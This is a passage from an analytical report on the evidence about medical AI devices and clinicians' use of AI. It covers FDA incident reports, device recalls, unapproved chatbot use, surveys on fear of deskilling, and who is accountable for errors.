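The 73% may be too high, since the counts given with it work out to 65%. Either way, a researcher often can't tell whether a clinician was involved.

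The database also doesn't track user errors, or how users and the software affected each other. In one case, an analysis of a patient's heart gave a false negative, and the patient later had serious chest pain. The company traced the mistake to a human analyst, but the event stayed on file as an injury linked to the device.

Automation bias is even less likely to appear in incident reports. If a mammography program leaves a tumour unmarked, the radiologist may be reassured and clear the woman. A program with a sensitivity of 80% misses one cancer in five when it works as intended, so nobody has a malfunction to report. Even if someone does file a report, it probably won't show whether the radiologist would have found the tumour without the software. The Swedish researchers were able to count the ECG errors that doctors left uncorrected by checking the tracings and records of a defined group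 of patients, but FDA reports don't come from a defined group.

Babic and colleagues point out other problems that this kind of reporting can't detect. If a model gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease that the patient doesn't have, one case can't show whether the model is faulty. Clinicians who find a tool useless may ignore it and report nothing.

The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. A company may have many reports because its product is widely used or because it reports problems conscientiously. The total also depends on how researchers select devices and match reports to them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts only 489 reports, which cover 36 devices and include one death.

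### Recalls

A recall is stronger evidence of a problem than a single report, because the manufacturer or the FDA has decided to act. Some recalls only correct the product, for example with a software update, and don't take it off the market. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8%), half of them within about 15 months of authorisation.

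Ren and colleagues recorded whether anyone had ever reported each kind of problem with a device. Of the 43 recalled devices, 12 had a usage problem on record, but that problem may not have caused the recall. Devices with a reported usage problem had an estimated 3.3 times the rate of recall of devices without one, though the 95% credible interval (0.97 to 10.71) just includes no difference. These data don't quite support the paper's statement that problems with how people used the devices "most often triggered recalls".

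The "usage" label is also too broad to separate someone ignoring the instructions from a clinician trusting a wrong answer. Physical parts probably explain some recalls as well, since manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices.

Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap shrinks a great deal after adjustment for other differences, so these raw rates are weaker evidence for testing devices before sale than they first appear. In Ren and colleagues' model, a typical device with no reported problems has an estimated risk of recall within a year of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the intervals overlap almost entirely.

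The researchers found no earlier safety report or notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices in the databases they searched. A hospital that relied on those databases would have had no warning about roughly half of the recalled devices.

### Why clinicians use chatbots outside the approved system

"Shadow AI" means AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval. It bypasses contained deployment, and general surveys of AI use can't show how common it is. O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, reports that 81% of physicians in an American Medical Association survey use AI at work, but the association's report describes the 81% as "awareness or use". Neither source distinguishes using a hospital's approved tool from using a public chatbot on a doctor's phone.

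Asking clinicians whether they use unapproved tools may not work well either, because many don't know which tools are approved. In a 2026 survey by the medical publisher Wolters Kluwer, only 27% of clinicians knew of a published AI policy at their workplace, according to *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*. Of those, 51%, or about 14% of all clinicians surveyed, knew that the policy listed approved and unapproved tools. A better survey would ask clinicians whether they had entered patient information into particular named chatbots, and the researchers would then check which ones each hospital allows.

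The privacy risk depends on what physicians use AI for. O'Reilly reports that they most often use it to summarise medical research and standards of care, which they can usually do without entering patient details. They also use it to write discharge instructions and document visits. These tasks normally require patient details, so doing them in a public chatbot could send confidential records outside the hospital.

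An inconvenient approved system gives clinicians a reason to use unapproved ones. Suppose a doctor asks 20 questions a day, and each takes two minutes with the hospital's tool and 30 seconds with a public chatbot. The public chatbot would save the doctor half an hour a day. A ban doesn't change that, and the doctor may see little risk in breaking it if the question seems harmless.

Stanford's experience suggests that a hospital can make an approved tool more convenient than a public chatbot by connecting it to patient records. SecureGPT was no more convenient, since users had to paste in text from the chart with either tool. ChatEHR removed that step, which made it faster than a public chatbot for questions about a patient's record.

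Tighter limits can also work against their purpose. Duke's two-year search window saves money, for example, but a doctor who needs an older scan report might paste it into an outside chatbot instead of reading it. The hospital would then have no control over access or the model's version, and no log of the question. Its records might look better, because they don't include errors made outside the approved system. This doesn't prove that inconvenience is the main cause of unapproved use, but a hospital could test that by anonymously asking staff about outside use before and after it improves its own tool.

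### The 74% who fear deskilling

News reports in 2026 that 74% of American clinicians feared deskilling drew on the same Wolters Kluwer survey. The share was 77% among doctors, 70% among nurses and 68% among patients. According to Healthcare Dive, the survey covered more than 350 health professionals and more than 250 patients, and Wolters Kluwer sells its own AI decision support. If the professionals were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, and the gap between doctors and nurses could be due to chance.

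The wording of the question probably matters more than the sample size. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*, the survey defined deskilling as an overreliance on AI that reduces skills and the ability to spot inaccuracies. A clinician worried only about overreliance could therefore have been counted as fearing deskilling. The answers are evidence of widespread worry, but not of actual skill loss, which the colonoscopy studies tried to measure.

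Such percentages can vary widely between surveys. In the 2026 survey, 74% of clinicians called hallucinations a major concern, but in an earlier report on shadow AI, Wolters Kluwer (2026) found that only 24% of providers were concerned about accuracy. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much within months. The respondents differed, and one survey may have asked people to rate each risk while the other asked them to pick a few.

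In the 2026 survey, 73% of clinicians were somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an AI answer was clinically valid without consulting another source, and 77% said they verify outputs. The experiments give reason to doubt this confidence. In the CORA experiment, for example, physicians often accepted a wrong answer when they thought its citations supported it.

About 90% of clinicians also wanted a human "expert-in-the-loop" to validate the sources and systems behind AI-generated content. This does not show support for human-in-the-loop review of each patient's case, because such experts could check a reference collection once for thousands of users without seeing any individual case.

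### What clinicians want to know, and who answers for mistakes

Interviews can explain the attitudes behind survey percentages. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts tended to focus on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output, whether it was relevant to their patient and what to do next. Their needs varied with their role, and they also learned what a system was good for by experimenting with it.

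This is a problem for rules that rely on disclosure. A manufacturer can publish its training data and validation results, as the FDA recommends, without telling a nurse what to do when a risk score conflicts with how the patient looks. Clinicians still need the technical facts in some form, because a tool can be easy to act on but still wrong. A sample of sixteen people is too small to show how common these views are, but it can reveal needs that a questionnaire didn't ask about.

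The clinicians largely left trust and accountability to their institutions, but they reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with errors or uncertainty. Similarly, in the American survey, only 22% of the clinicians who knew of an AI policy at their workplace, or about 6% of everyone surveyed, said it set out which responsibilities belonged to clinicians and which to the AI tools. Some of the others may work under a policy they haven't read, but a doctor who doesn't know who is responsible for checking an answer may assume that someone else has done it.
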